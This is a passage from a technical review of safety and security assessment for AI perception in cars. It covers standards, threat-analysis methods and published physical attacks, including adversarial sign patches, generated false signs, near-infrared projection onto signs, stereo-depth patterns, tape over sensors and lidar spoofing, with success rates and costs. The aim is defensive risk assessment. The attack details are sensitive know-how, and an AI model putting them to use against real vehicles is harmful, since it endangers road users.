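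ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), complements the two older standards with guidance for AI. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that its AI system poses no unreasonable risk. For robustness, it recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data. However, it concentrates on machine learning in general and does not discuss deep neural networks in detail.

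*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which engineers following ISO/PAS 8800 derive an AI system's safety requirements. They include the system's functions, the safety requirements it inherits from the vehicle, the range of inputs it must handle, safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear in use. A TARA is not on the list. A team could still add altered signs to the range of inputs, but someone working on security would probably have to suggest it.

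It is also difficult to decide how robust the AI component must be. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for that component, such as error rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that such targets do not exist for Level 3 systems. The makers of the motorway pilot could therefore measure how often its sign reader fails in fog without knowing what failure rate to aim for. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026.

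UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, comes closest to a joint view. It identifies adversarial vulnerability as a problem with neural networks, along with non-determinism, where a system may respond differently to the same input. Manufacturers must rigorously justify their safety claims, so a manufacturer claiming that its car reliably recognises stop signs would have to address altered signs as well as dirty ones. Like ISO/PAS 8800, the standard leaves the manufacturer to build the safety argument.

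### The European recommendations of 2021

In a 2021 report for the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and Joint Research Centre (JRC), Dede and colleagues recommended assessing safety and security together. They wanted manufacturers to check models and data against both unexpected situations and deliberate manipulation throughout the system's life. For example, engineers could replay a situation before and after a software update to see whether the car's decisions had changed.

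They also proposed defining an "AI incident" as any case in which the vehicle's planned behaviour could cause harm, whether the cause is an attack or a failure in the machine-learning pipeline. This is practical because investigators often will not know the cause at first. The report recommends keeping records that let investigators reconstruct a decision afterwards, and considering penetration tests that cover weaknesses specific to AI.

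An experiment in the report illustrates how safety and security overlap. The researchers slightly altered a digital image of a road so that a sign detector reported more than 100 signs instead of two. The attack required access to the image data inside the car, but it could cause a slow response and missed signs, which a safety engineer would also expect from an overloaded computer.

There seems to be no public survey of how many manufacturers follow these recommendations. Judging by the rules, uptake seems to be partial. The threat list in UN Regulation 155 still does not mention machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 takes account of weaknesses that appear in use, but mainly from the safety side. The Netherlands has proposed adding an AI management system that would come close to what the 2021 report recommended.

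### Starting from the losses

STPA-Sec is a security version of systems-theoretic process analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts begin with the losses the system must prevent and work back to the interactions that could cause them. In *Cyber-physical Security Analysis of Teleoperated Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Ghosh (2024) applied both STPA-Sec and the ISO/SAE 21434 TARA to software that classifies objects in camera images.

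The STPA-Sec analysis starts with losses such as death, injury and damage to the vehicle. Ghosh then identifies hazards that could lead to them: the car fails to react to an object in its path, or it reacts to one that does not exist or does not matter. Ghosh also models how the car's functions exchange information. The model includes the objects on the road, because the camera depends on what they look like. For each element, Ghosh asks what would happen if its information were wrong, late, missing or available to the wrong recipient, and then looks for causes.

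The causes of an object looking wrong to the camera include physical damage to the object, damage to the lens, tape or paint, projected images and adversarial patterns. Listing accidental wear and deliberate attacks together lets engineers look for a countermeasure that deals with several of these causes.

Ghosh starts the TARA from seven assets, including the camera, its images and the classification code, and uses STRIDE to find 23 threats. Ghosh concludes that STPA-Sec is better at finding dangerous interactions with the surroundings, since ISO/SAE 21434 is designed for a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The motorway pilot example shows that analysts can include an altered road sign in a TARA, but only if they think of it themselves. The TARA has the advantage of rating each risk, which STPA-Sec has no built-in way to do.

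The ratings can still contain errors. In Ghosh's example, a remote attack that creates lens flare scores 34 points, which should mean very low feasibility, but the table lists it as medium. This raises the attack's risk value for severe injuries from 1 to 4. Ghosh presents the figures only as examples, but the error shows why another team should check the arithmetic of a TARA as well as its assumptions.

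Ghosh also combines the two methods. Analysts use STPA-Sec to find the causes, sort them into STRIDE's categories, and calculate the risk as

R = (1 + I × F) / (1 + C + D)

where I is the impact, F the attack feasibility, C how well the car or a person can control the attack's effects, and D how easily they can detect it. C and D each range from 0 to 2. If I and F are both 2, the risk is 5 when nobody can detect or control the attack, and about 1.7 when C and D are both 1. Controllability thus enters the security analysis, as it does a HARA.

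An added factor in the feasibility rating covers the model's robustness in normal, abnormal and adversarial conditions, so a poor result in fog could raise the rating of an attack. This is useful if the same weakness causes the failure in fog and makes the attack possible. But a model may handle fog well and still fail on a crafted pattern, so a team should keep the separate results as well as the combined score.

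### Putting errors straight into the object list

If the cause of an error matters less than its effect, testers can use error injection without knowing whether dirt, a software fault or an attacker would produce the error. They change the perception output directly, for example by deleting a car from the object list or adding one that does not exist, and watch how the vehicle responds.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues tested this in simulation in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). An automated car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights, where five other cars had the right of way and accelerated to 54 km/h. The automated car looked for a gap and adjusted its speed to reach the crossing at the right time. The researchers ran 8,695 crossings without injected errors and 9,661 with the injection module switched on.

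They injected six types of error, whose effects on the odds of a collision appear below. A value of 2 means the odds were twice those in the runs without injection, in which roughly one crossing in a hundred ended in a collision.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision relative to normal runs |
|---|---|
| A real car is missing | 5.20 |
| Part of the field of view is blind | 4.92 |
| Objects appear at the wrong angle | 2.52 |
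| A car appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Objects appear at the wrong distance | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

The results varied widely around the averages. Removing or inventing the first car in the traffic raised the odds of a collision to about six times normal, while doing the same with the third car lowered them to about a quarter of normal. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Shifting objects by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while shifts to the left made no significant difference.

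An error probability of 1% or 5% did not significantly change the odds of a collision, while 50% raised them to 8.53 times normal. In the intermittent runs, this probability applied to every software cycle, about 70 times a second. In the permanent runs, it applied only once, at the start, so at a probability of 1%, about 99 runs in 100 contained no error. The weak effect at low probabilities therefore partly reflects how seldom errors occurred, and the researchers recommend counting the actual errors in future.

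This design also casts doubt on another result. Nascimento and colleagues found that the smallest distance between the cars fell on average from 8.62 to 7.02 metres when the module was on. In the permanent runs, it fell by 1.73 metres, although only about 18% of those runs should have contained an error. For errors alone to explain this, the distance in the affected runs would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres, which is more than the original distance. Switching on the module probably changed something else in the simulation. The collision figures do not have this problem.

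The researchers used one crossing, a simplified controller, and perception based on the simulator's own data, so the figures do not apply directly to real cars. The method lets a safety team and a security team share one set of tests, but neither team can use it to determine how likely an error is or whether an attacker could produce it.

### What tests of worn and dirty sensors cover

Safety researchers already run some tests that security teams could use. In *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) studied long-term wear and dirt, not attacks, for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They imitated tar, tree sap, scratches, poor repairs and trapped spruce needles, first on separate sensors and then on three production vehicles.

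In one set of tests, researchers covered the forward radar but left the camera clear, then drove at about 40 km/h towards a soft dummy car. On the first vehicle, both the collision warning and automatic emergency braking failed in 6 of the 14 trials with the radar covered. The other two vehicles warned and braked in every trial. All three could still follow a moving car with adaptive cruise control, which the researchers think may be due to sensor fusion and the longer time available to detect the car ahead.

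The vehicles also differed in how well they detected the problem. After the failures, the researchers repeated the test with the most severe covering on the first vehicle's radar, and the car took about three runs, or 15 minutes, to report that the radar functions were unavailable. The third vehicle displayed warnings although its braking still worked, and the second never displayed any.

Covering the cameras affected lane detection on both vehicles tested, but heavier coverings did not always cause more errors. On one vehicle, a thick layer of shellac caused fewer errors than thinner ones, perhaps because it contained fewer air bubbles. The researchers ran only one lane test per condition, and the other vehicle missed the left lane line about 60% of the time even with a clean camera. They would need more runs to separate the effect of the coverings from ordinary variation.

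For a security team, these tests cover the simplest kind of attack, in which someone obstructs a sensor, because tar weakens a radar's signal in the same way whether it came from the road or a vandal. The 15-minute delay also matters, since a brief attack might be over before the car reported a fault. The study did not include false radar echoes, patterns designed to mislead a network, or poisoned models, so a car that passed all its tests could still be vulnerable to them.

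### When the attacker chooses the moment

A joint analysis would underestimate some threats if it used the frequency of natural failures to estimate the likelihood of attacks. A safety engineer can estimate how often sensors get dirty or drivers meet low sun, but an attacker can wait for the situation in which an error would do the most harm, or create it.

Redundancy illustrates the problem. Suppose a camera misses a stationary car once in 1,000 encounters, and a radar does so equally often for unrelated reasons. Both would miss the same car about once in a million encounters. This calculation does not apply to an attacker who interferes with both sensors at once. Similarly, in the simulated crossing, errors affecting the third car made collisions less likely, but an attacker who understood the traffic would choose the first car.

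Attackers, unlike dirt on a camera, also adapt when engineers improve the system. Someone who finds that the car now checks lidar against radar may look for a way to deceive both.

Supporters of joint assessment can accept all of this, because the two analyses do not need to share a probability. Pavlitska and colleagues keep exposure in the HARA and feasibility in the TARA. The teams share the description of the system, the list of weaknesses, the severity of the consequences and many of the tests. In error injection, the safety team could draw errors at random to imitate natural failures, while the security team searches for the worst car, moment and duration.

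The safety and security teams also need to agree on countermeasures, because a measure that helps one team can create work for the other. For example, an attacker can trigger Ma's safety watchdog on purpose. If the security team responded by making the watchdog less sensitive, the car might keep using a sensor that had really failed.

A failed wear test can show that an attacker needs hardly any skill, though a pass is little evidence that the system would withstand a skilled one. If covering the radar disables emergency braking, an attacker needs only access to a parked car, and no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment. Ghosh gives a similar attack, a sticker on a camera lens, just 4 points for the access it needs, which makes its feasibility high. The security team could put the same score into its TARA as soon as the safety team reported the failed test.

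## Whether camera attacks work on production vehicles

In the motorway pilot's TARA, the altered speed-limit sign had the highest risk value. The analysts assumed that an expert could design the alteration on a public model and that the manufacturer's model would misread it too. Researchers have tested similar assumptions on a few production cars. On one car, two patterns hid a stop sign in every run, but most patterns never worked on any car. Attacks that make a car display a sign that isn't there have since been much more successful.

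Researchers measure the success rate of an attack by running a model on stored images, connecting a real camera to a model, simulating a whole vehicle, or driving a production car past the attack. A high rate on stored images is weak evidence that the attack will work on a production car, which has its own camera and model, and further software that decides what to display.

### How attackers design a misleading sign

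The attacker looks for an alteration to an image of a sign that makes the model give the output the attacker wants. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from that target. With the model's gradients, the attacker can adjust the alteration step by step to reduce the loss until the output changes.

An alteration that works on one stored image often fails on the road, where the camera sees the sign from many distances and angles and in changing light. Attackers therefore optimise over many simulated views at once, a method called expectation over transformation:

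minimise E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)] + λ‖δ‖

Here t is a random change of size, angle or brightness, E is the average over these changes, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the alteration. The weight λ sets a trade-off, because a stronger alteration works under more of these changes but is easier for people to notice.

The simulated views never match the road exactly. A distant sign covers only a few pixels, so fine detail in the pattern disappears. A steep viewing angle squeezes the pattern, and sunlight, shade and the printer's inks change its colours.

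Not knowing the target's model is often a bigger obstacle. The attacker must optimise on a substitute and may exploit a quirk that the target does not share. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (C. Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an older attack on eight detectors. The attack succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector its designers had used, 20.4% on another, and fewer than 7% on each of the remaining six.

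### A test on a real car in 2019

In 2019, Keen Lab used stickers to lead a Tesla into the oncoming lane. The same year, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the automotive supplier Harman tested altered speed-limit signs on a production car (*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, 2019). They knew nothing about the car's sign reader and could see only its final output. They had expected fewer than 5% of their signs to fool it.

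To avoid printing hundreds of signs, the team displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television and photographed them from various positions. A second model, which they had not used to design the signs, classified the photographs. It misclassified about 100 candidates in more than 90% of the positions from which it recognized the original sign. The team chose by hand which of these to print.

The team drove the car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in Israel's Negev desert. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The team counted a false speed limit as a success, along with an unexpected reaction in which the sign reader froze for about a minute. They counted an ignored sign as a failure, although a researcher trying to hide signs would have counted it as a success.

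The 40% success rate applies only to the signs left after Morgulis and colleagues had discarded more than nine in ten candidates, not to altered signs in general. A real attacker could easily make the same selection, though. The main weakness of the result is that it comes from a single car, with a sign reader that is now at least seven years old.

### Four cars and 90 attack runs

The fullest evidence on production cars comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, written for the NDSS 2025 security conference. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they disclose only that the four are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

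The researchers tested hiding attacks, in which stickers on a genuine sign stop the car from detecting it. They chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because in physical tests each had fooled models it wasn't designed on. The attacks' developers had not released their code, so the researchers rebuilt all three. When tested on the models used to design them, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5% of cases for RP2 (63.5% in the original paper), 84.5% for SIB (originally 60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (originally 98.8%).

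The team designed each attack against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each type of sign. One car could read only stop signs, two could read only speed-limit signs, and one could read both. The team therefore had five sign-reading functions to attack, and it tested each one three times with every pattern for that type of sign.

The test drives took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 metres from the sign and travelled at 8 km/h. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed-limit sign.

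| Function | Runs in which the car displayed the unaltered sign | Patterns that hid the sign | Successful attack runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Car 2, stop sign | 3 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 18 |
| Car 2, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Car 3, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Car 4, speed limit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Total | 15 of 15 | 2 of 30 | 6 of 90 |

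The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer to unfamiliar models. The papers' individual rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work on these cars. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and had worked on an unnamed commercial car in its developers' tests, but it failed on all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest reported rate, 18.9%, but one of its patterns hid the stop sign from car 2 every time.

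The other successful pattern was an SIB pattern. RP2 worked only when the team designed it on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when they designed it on YOLOv5. Success seems to depend on a chance match between one pattern and one detector. When they match, the same sign in the same light probably produces much the same error on every approach. That would explain why each pattern worked in all three runs or in none.

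Wang and colleagues could not look inside car 2 to find out why its stop-sign function was so vulnerable. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned it to avoid false alarms, which would make it more likely to reject an odd-looking sign. The car might also run an older model, because new designs take years to reach production. Neither explanation alone accounts for the car's success with speed-limit signs, so the manufacturer may have tuned the two functions differently.

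### What an attacker would make of these results

The 6.67% is the success rate of an attacker who picks a pattern at random. A real attacker would not do that, because someone who owned the same model of car could try all six patterns in private and use only the one that worked. One of the five functions was vulnerable to this approach. An attacker could have found this out in an afternoon, since Wang's team needed a little over two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each.

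The manufacturer of the motorway pilot therefore cannot raise the "knowledge of the item" score for the altered sign just because most attacks transfer poorly. It would need to test its own sign reader with many patterns, and one pattern that reliably worked would justify keeping the score at 0.

Three runs per pattern are also too few to rule out an attack that works only some of the time. A pattern that succeeded in 40% of approaches would fail all three runs about one time in five. Wang and colleagues doubt that a few more runs would have changed the results, because the car's camera captures the sign many times on each approach. They could not do 30 runs per pattern because the daylight would have changed too much.

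The team estimates that its results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high because it counts all sales of the five possible brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four brands. Two models of the same brand may use different cameras and suppliers.

### When the car remembers the sign

While investigating the low success rate, the researchers found that three of the cars kept signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still displayed the sign every time, while Car 1 never did. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object for no more than about three seconds, but the three cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

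This memory makes hiding a sign harder because the attack has to work throughout the approach. If the car detects the sign even briefly, it will still display the sign at the right moment. The memory also makes it easier to get the car to display a false sign, since one brief detection is enough.

Researchers usually report the average share of video frames in which an attack works, which ignores this effect. Wang and colleagues propose two replacements, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a sign appear:

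SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)

The researchers divide the car's approach to the sign into n stretches and measure the attack's success rate, fᵢ, in each one. The symbol ∏ means that they multiply the results for all stretches. The car has m = d/(v × t) chances to memorise a sign, where d is the distance at which it can first detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to memorise a detection.

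In one example, a car can detect a sign from 30 metres, and an attack works in 90%, 80% and 50% of frames in three 10-metre stretches, an average of 73%. At 10 metres per second, with a memory time of one second, the car has three chances to detect the sign, so m/n is 1. A hiding attack must work in all three stretches, so its probability of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%. An attack that creates a false sign fails only if it fails in all three, so its probability of success is 1 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 99%. The table gives results for different speeds and memory times.

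| Speed | Time to memorise a sign | Chances (m) | Hiding attack succeeds | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 1 second | 3 | 36% | 99% |
| 36 km/h | 0.5 seconds | 6 | 13% | 99.99% |
| 72 km/h | 1 second | 1.5 | 60% | 90% |

A faster car has less time to detect a partly hidden sign, so hiding attacks become easier as speed rises. In the rooftop tests, the cars drove at 8 km/h, which gave them about six times as many chances to detect the sign as they would have had at 48 km/h. The attacks might therefore have succeeded more often on a real road.

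Wang and colleagues calculated SysHA for the three hiding attacks, using stop signs and the public models the attacks were designed on. RP2 hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. It hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average over all distances, but its SysHA was 6.6%. SIB had an average of 87.1% and a SysHA of 45.1%, and FTE had an average of 47.5% and a SysHA of 5.2%. On six models that the attacks were not designed for, the three attacks together had an average of 39.1% and a mean SysHA of 12.6%.

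These figures depend strongly on the memory time, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows exactly. The parked-car tests showed only that one second is enough. For RP2 at 48 km/h, the formula gives about 15% if the car needs one second and about 2% if it needs half a second. The published 6.6% is an average over three speeds and twenty memory times from 0.05 to 1 second.

The formulas also assume that an attack's success in one stretch of the approach is independent of its success in the others. The road tests suggest that it isn't, because two patterns hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all six runs, even though the car kept signs in memory and had a long time to detect them. An attack that works 80% of the time in each of three stretches hides the sign 51% of the time if the stretches are independent, but 80% of the time if it always works in all three or in none. SysHA is therefore likely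 to underestimate an attack that suits its target well, and SysAA may overestimate one that does not.

Memory cannot be the only reason the attacks failed on production cars, because Car 1 had no such memory and still resisted all six patterns.

Frame by frame, SIB's hiding attack looked about three times as effective as its false-sign attack on the model used to design them. With memory included, the false-sign attack was more effective, with a success rate of 87.6% compared with 45.1% for the hiding attack. The gap was wider on models not used to design the attacks, at 64.2% to 12.4%.

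Because the vehicle stores signs once it detects them, a defence against a hiding attack needs to reveal the sign for only a moment, while a defence against a false sign has to work throughout the approach.

The motorway pilot's altered sign is a third case, because the attacker wants the car to read 80 as 120. Wang's team did not test this kind of attack. If the car replaces earlier readings with later ones, the attack has to work just before the car reaches the sign. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from a distance, where the pattern covers the fewest pixels. A tester can find out which rule a car follows by swapping one ordinary sign for another as the car approaches.

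### Newer attacks and where researchers tested them

Three attacks published since September 2025 show how much the evidence depends on the type of test. DiffSign, by Ma and colleagues, uses an image generator to make pictures that a sign-recognition system mistakes for a sign. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) describes projecting a pattern of invisible near-infrared light onto a real sign. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) describes using repeating patterns to mislead pairs of cameras that measure distance.

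| Attack | Model | Real camera | Simulated vehicle | Production vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sign (DiffSign) | 82.7% on average over eight detectors | 83.3% of video frames | Car stopped in 10 of 10 runs | Car displayed the false sign in 97% of passes (two cars) |
| Near-infrared pattern | Up to 100% in dim light | 80–100% when still, 80–99% of frames when moving | None reported | None reported |
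| Repeating pattern against stereo depth | Affected three learned depth models | Moved obstacles up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer | Worked at up to 40 km/h | None reported |

### Generated signs

The images used in older false-sign attacks often look like coloured noise. DiffSign generates images from a written description or a reference picture, and they look more like graffiti or an advertisement, such as a red shape with a ghost on it. The attacker could put the image on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

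For the camera tests, Ma and colleagues printed the pictures and filmed them from up to 30 metres away, at different angles, with a camera configured like those in Baidu's Apollo system. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The false 5 km/h limit worked in more than 96% of frames in all three conditions.

In simulation, the false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three versions of older attacks never made it stop. The car recognised the older SIB pattern only at short range, which left too little time to react.

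The researchers tested two unnamed production cars on a sunny afternoon. One car classified one picture as a 5 km/h limit, and the other classified a different picture as a "children crossing" warning. The researchers placed the pictures in front of the car or to the side and drove past ten times in each set-up. Between passes, they moved the car away and cleared its memory so that a success on one pass could not affect the next.

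This 97% is much higher than the 6.67% for hiding attacks, as the analysis of memory would predict. However, the researchers also used different cars and a new way of making the pictures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. They recorded only what the car displayed, so the result does not show that a production car would brake. They did not test the false stop sign on these cars, because one of them could not read stop signs.

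The pictures are also less discreet than graffiti. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, and only 41% thought it likely to appear in daily life. The attack can still work if people find the picture odd, as long as no one removes it.

Ma and colleagues tried several defences on research models, with poor results. Heavy compression or blurring of the image stopped some attacks but not others. Three tools that search for suspicious patches traded security against normal performance. NAPGuard kept 97% of ordinary sign detections, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. NutNet cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the model then detected only 4% of ordinary signs, too few for use in a car. With the third tool, SAC, the attack succeeded 58% of the time.

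A defence called ContraNet, which checks whether an image's meaning fits the model's answer, detected the pictures without text but missed those with text. When Ma's team generated stop signs without the word "STOP", people recognised only 19% of them as stop signs, while the model recognised 82%. The team therefore suggests training models to give more weight to text. An attacker would then have to include readable words, which would make the fake easier for people to notice.

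A car could also compare the sign with a map, since a 5 km/h limit on a motorway is suspicious. Manufacturers may not do this often. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign reading, and for 12 found no mention of any source other than the camera. A map would be less help at roadworks, where a temporary limit should differ from the stored one.

### Infrared light on a genuine sign

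Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. A filter can block this light, but according to Zimmer and colleagues, many car makers leave it out because it makes the camera worse in the dark. Without the filter, an attacker can hide a lamp near a sign and project a pattern that appears only in the camera's image. The equipment costs less than $50.

The attacker needs a model that returns confidence scores, but it does not have to be the one in the car. Zimmer's team designed patterns on one model and tested them on others. Between 56% and 77% of the patterns worked on models that classify a cropped image of a sign, and about 93% worked on detectors that search a whole scene.

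In the physical tests, the team pointed a camera without an infrared filter at real signs and fed the images to open models. They tried to make the models read a speed limit as lower or higher, read a stop sign as a speed limit, misread a sign in any way, or miss it entirely. With a stationary camera outdoors, ten patterns for each goal succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. When the team drove past the signs with the camera mounted in a car, the attacks worked in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames at 10 km/h and 84.4% to 98.0% at 30 km/h, depending on the goal.

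Daylight is the main limit on the attack. The outdoor tests took place with about 1,000 lux on the sign, while Wang's team measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on sunny afternoons. In digital tests, attempts to turn higher speed limits into the lowest one succeeded 96.1% of the time at 10 lux but only 41.1% at 4,000 lux. The attack is therefore a threat mainly at dusk, at night, in tunnels and in car parks. An approaching car's headlights made no significant difference.

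General defences gave limited protection. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 95.2% of digital tests. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, reduced the success rate to 62.9%, and smoothing the image reduced it to between 61.8% and 67.7%.

Zimmer and colleagues did better with a check designed for this attack. A second model divides the image of the sign into separate shapes, and the car rejects the sign if it has too many. With a stationary camera, about 2% of attacks got through, and the system accepted every ordinary sign. From a moving car, 25.3% of attacks got through, probably because distant signs are too small to divide properly.

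The check may do worse in practice. The team chose the check's threshold using the same images they used to measure its performance, and they set the limit at 22 shapes for the stationary camera but 9 for the moving one. A production car would need one rule that works in both cases. An attacker who knew about the check could also look for patterns made of fewer shapes.

The team did not test any manufacturer's sign reader, so it is unclear how many production cars are vulnerable. They reported the attack to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and two sensor makers. As a simple first check, a manufacturer can test whether its camera records light from an infrared lamp.

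### False distances from stereo cameras

A stereo system has two cameras side by side. It finds the same point in both images and measures how far the point has shifted between them. Distance is inversely proportional to this shift. If an object 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels, a shift of 8 pixels would mean 15 metres and a shift of 16 pixels would mean 7.5 metres.

Each stripe in a repeating pattern looks like its neighbours, so the software may match a stripe in one image to the wrong stripe in the other and calculate the wrong distance. The attacker does not need to know the model or optimise a pattern for it.

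Bhupathiraju and colleagues found the weakness in two standard matching algorithms, three learned models, a system that combines stereo images with lidar, and two commercial stereo cameras. With one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test with real equipment, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. They tested higher speeds, up to 40 km/h, only in simulation.

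The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test at a closed site in which researchers projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. The lidar combination was also vulnerable, so a second sensor does not always correct the first. A production car with separate radar or lidar checks might still reject the false distance, and one that relies on a single camera does not match stereo images.

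Existing defences did not stop the attack. The researchers propose checking the matching scores. If several positions match almost equally well, the software can treat the distance as ambiguous and discard the false value. For learned models, they changed how the model responds to repeating patterns. According to the University of Florida, just adding more training examples would leave the cause in place.

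Ordinary fences can cause the same error without an attacker. A safety team could therefore start by driving past fences, railings and striped barriers, and report any false distances to the security team.

### Tape over the sensor

The attacks described so far change what is in front of the car. Researchers from Munich instead changed the sensor's view by sticking tape over a camera or lidar. They presented this perspective-shift attack at the USENIX VehicleSec conference in August 2026 (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*). The attacker has to touch the car, but both sensors are accessible from outside, and few drivers check them for tape.

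An altered sign can affect every car that passes it, while tape on a sensor affects only one car but does so for the whole journey. Many cars warn about blocked sensors, which gives some protection if the tape blocks the view. The warning may be slow, since one car in the US tests of dirty sensors took about 15 minutes to report a covered radar. If the tape only shifts the view, as the attack's name suggests, the sensor may appear to work normally. The car could compare the positions of objects in the camera and lidar data, but this would not help if the attacker had shifted both in the same way.

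Laskov describes the access the attack requires but not how often it succeeds. A manufacturer could score the access in its TARA now, but would have to test its own sensors to learn whether the tape changes the object list and whether the car detects the tampering before it starts to move.

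## Whether lidar, radar and positioning attacks work on moving vehicles

A camera only receives light, so attackers usually try to mislead it by changing the scene. Lidar and radar send out a signal and measure its echo, and a positioning receiver picks up signals from satellites. An attacker can imitate all of these signals. Researchers first did this to a lidar in 2015, but for years they worked at short range with sensors that hardly moved. Recent lidar attacks have worked on a car travelling at 60 km/h, although a person, rather than the driving software, was controlling the car.

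### How a false return adds or hides an object

A lidar calculates distance from the time its laser pulse takes to return:

d = cΔt / 2

where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between firing and return. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds gives a distance of 30 metres. If a stronger false pulse reaches the sensor after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar may record a point at 15 metres instead.

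If an attacker puts enough false points in the right places, the detection network may report a car on an empty road. Replacing the real returns from a pedestrian's direction with false ones can also hide the pedestrian, because the points then appear at random distances or at distances so short that the lidar discards them.

The 2015 attack sent the lidar's own pulses back to it after a delay, so the false object could not appear closer than the attacker. Later attackers predicted when the lidar would fire and timed their pulses to arrive early. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports that attackers could place 200 false points in the point cloud of a Velodyne VLP-16, an early rotating lidar. A real car close ahead produces about 2,000 points, so these attacks worked only if the detector accepted a much sparser pattern as a car.

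Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues removed this limit with better optics and electronics in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023). They injected more than 6,000 points into a stationary VLP-16 lidar from up to 10 metres away. They could form the shapes of a car and a person, so an attacker with this much control no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detector.

### What newer sensors changed

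The VLP-16 fires in a fixed, predictable order. Many newer lidars randomize the timing of their pulses, and some also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in a pattern and rejecting returns that do not match it. Manufacturers added both features to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also make attacks harder. Sato's team measured how many false points it could inject into seven lidar models.

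| Lidar | Relevant feature | False points | Could the attacker choose their shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | Fixed timing, one laser at a time | 6,523 | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fixed timing, two lasers at a time | 9,711 | No |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | No |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | No |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | No |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | No |
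| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | No |

The VLP-16, which nearly all earlier studies had used, was the only model on which the attacker could draw a chosen shape. Results from those studies are therefore weak evidence about cars with newer lidars. Random timing is also more effective in some products than in others. In the table, the Horizon accepted almost 700 times as many false points as the OS1-32.

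An attacker can hide an object without injecting a precise shape. Sato's team flooded the lidar with so many pulses that nearly every measurement picked up a false one, which scattered the real object's points. This attack is closer to jamming than to spoofing, and the attacker does not need to know the lidar's timing. It could remove more than 5,000 points from a 10-by-10-metre area, enough to hide five cars. Fingerprinting largely stopped this version of the attack.

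### Tests at driving speed

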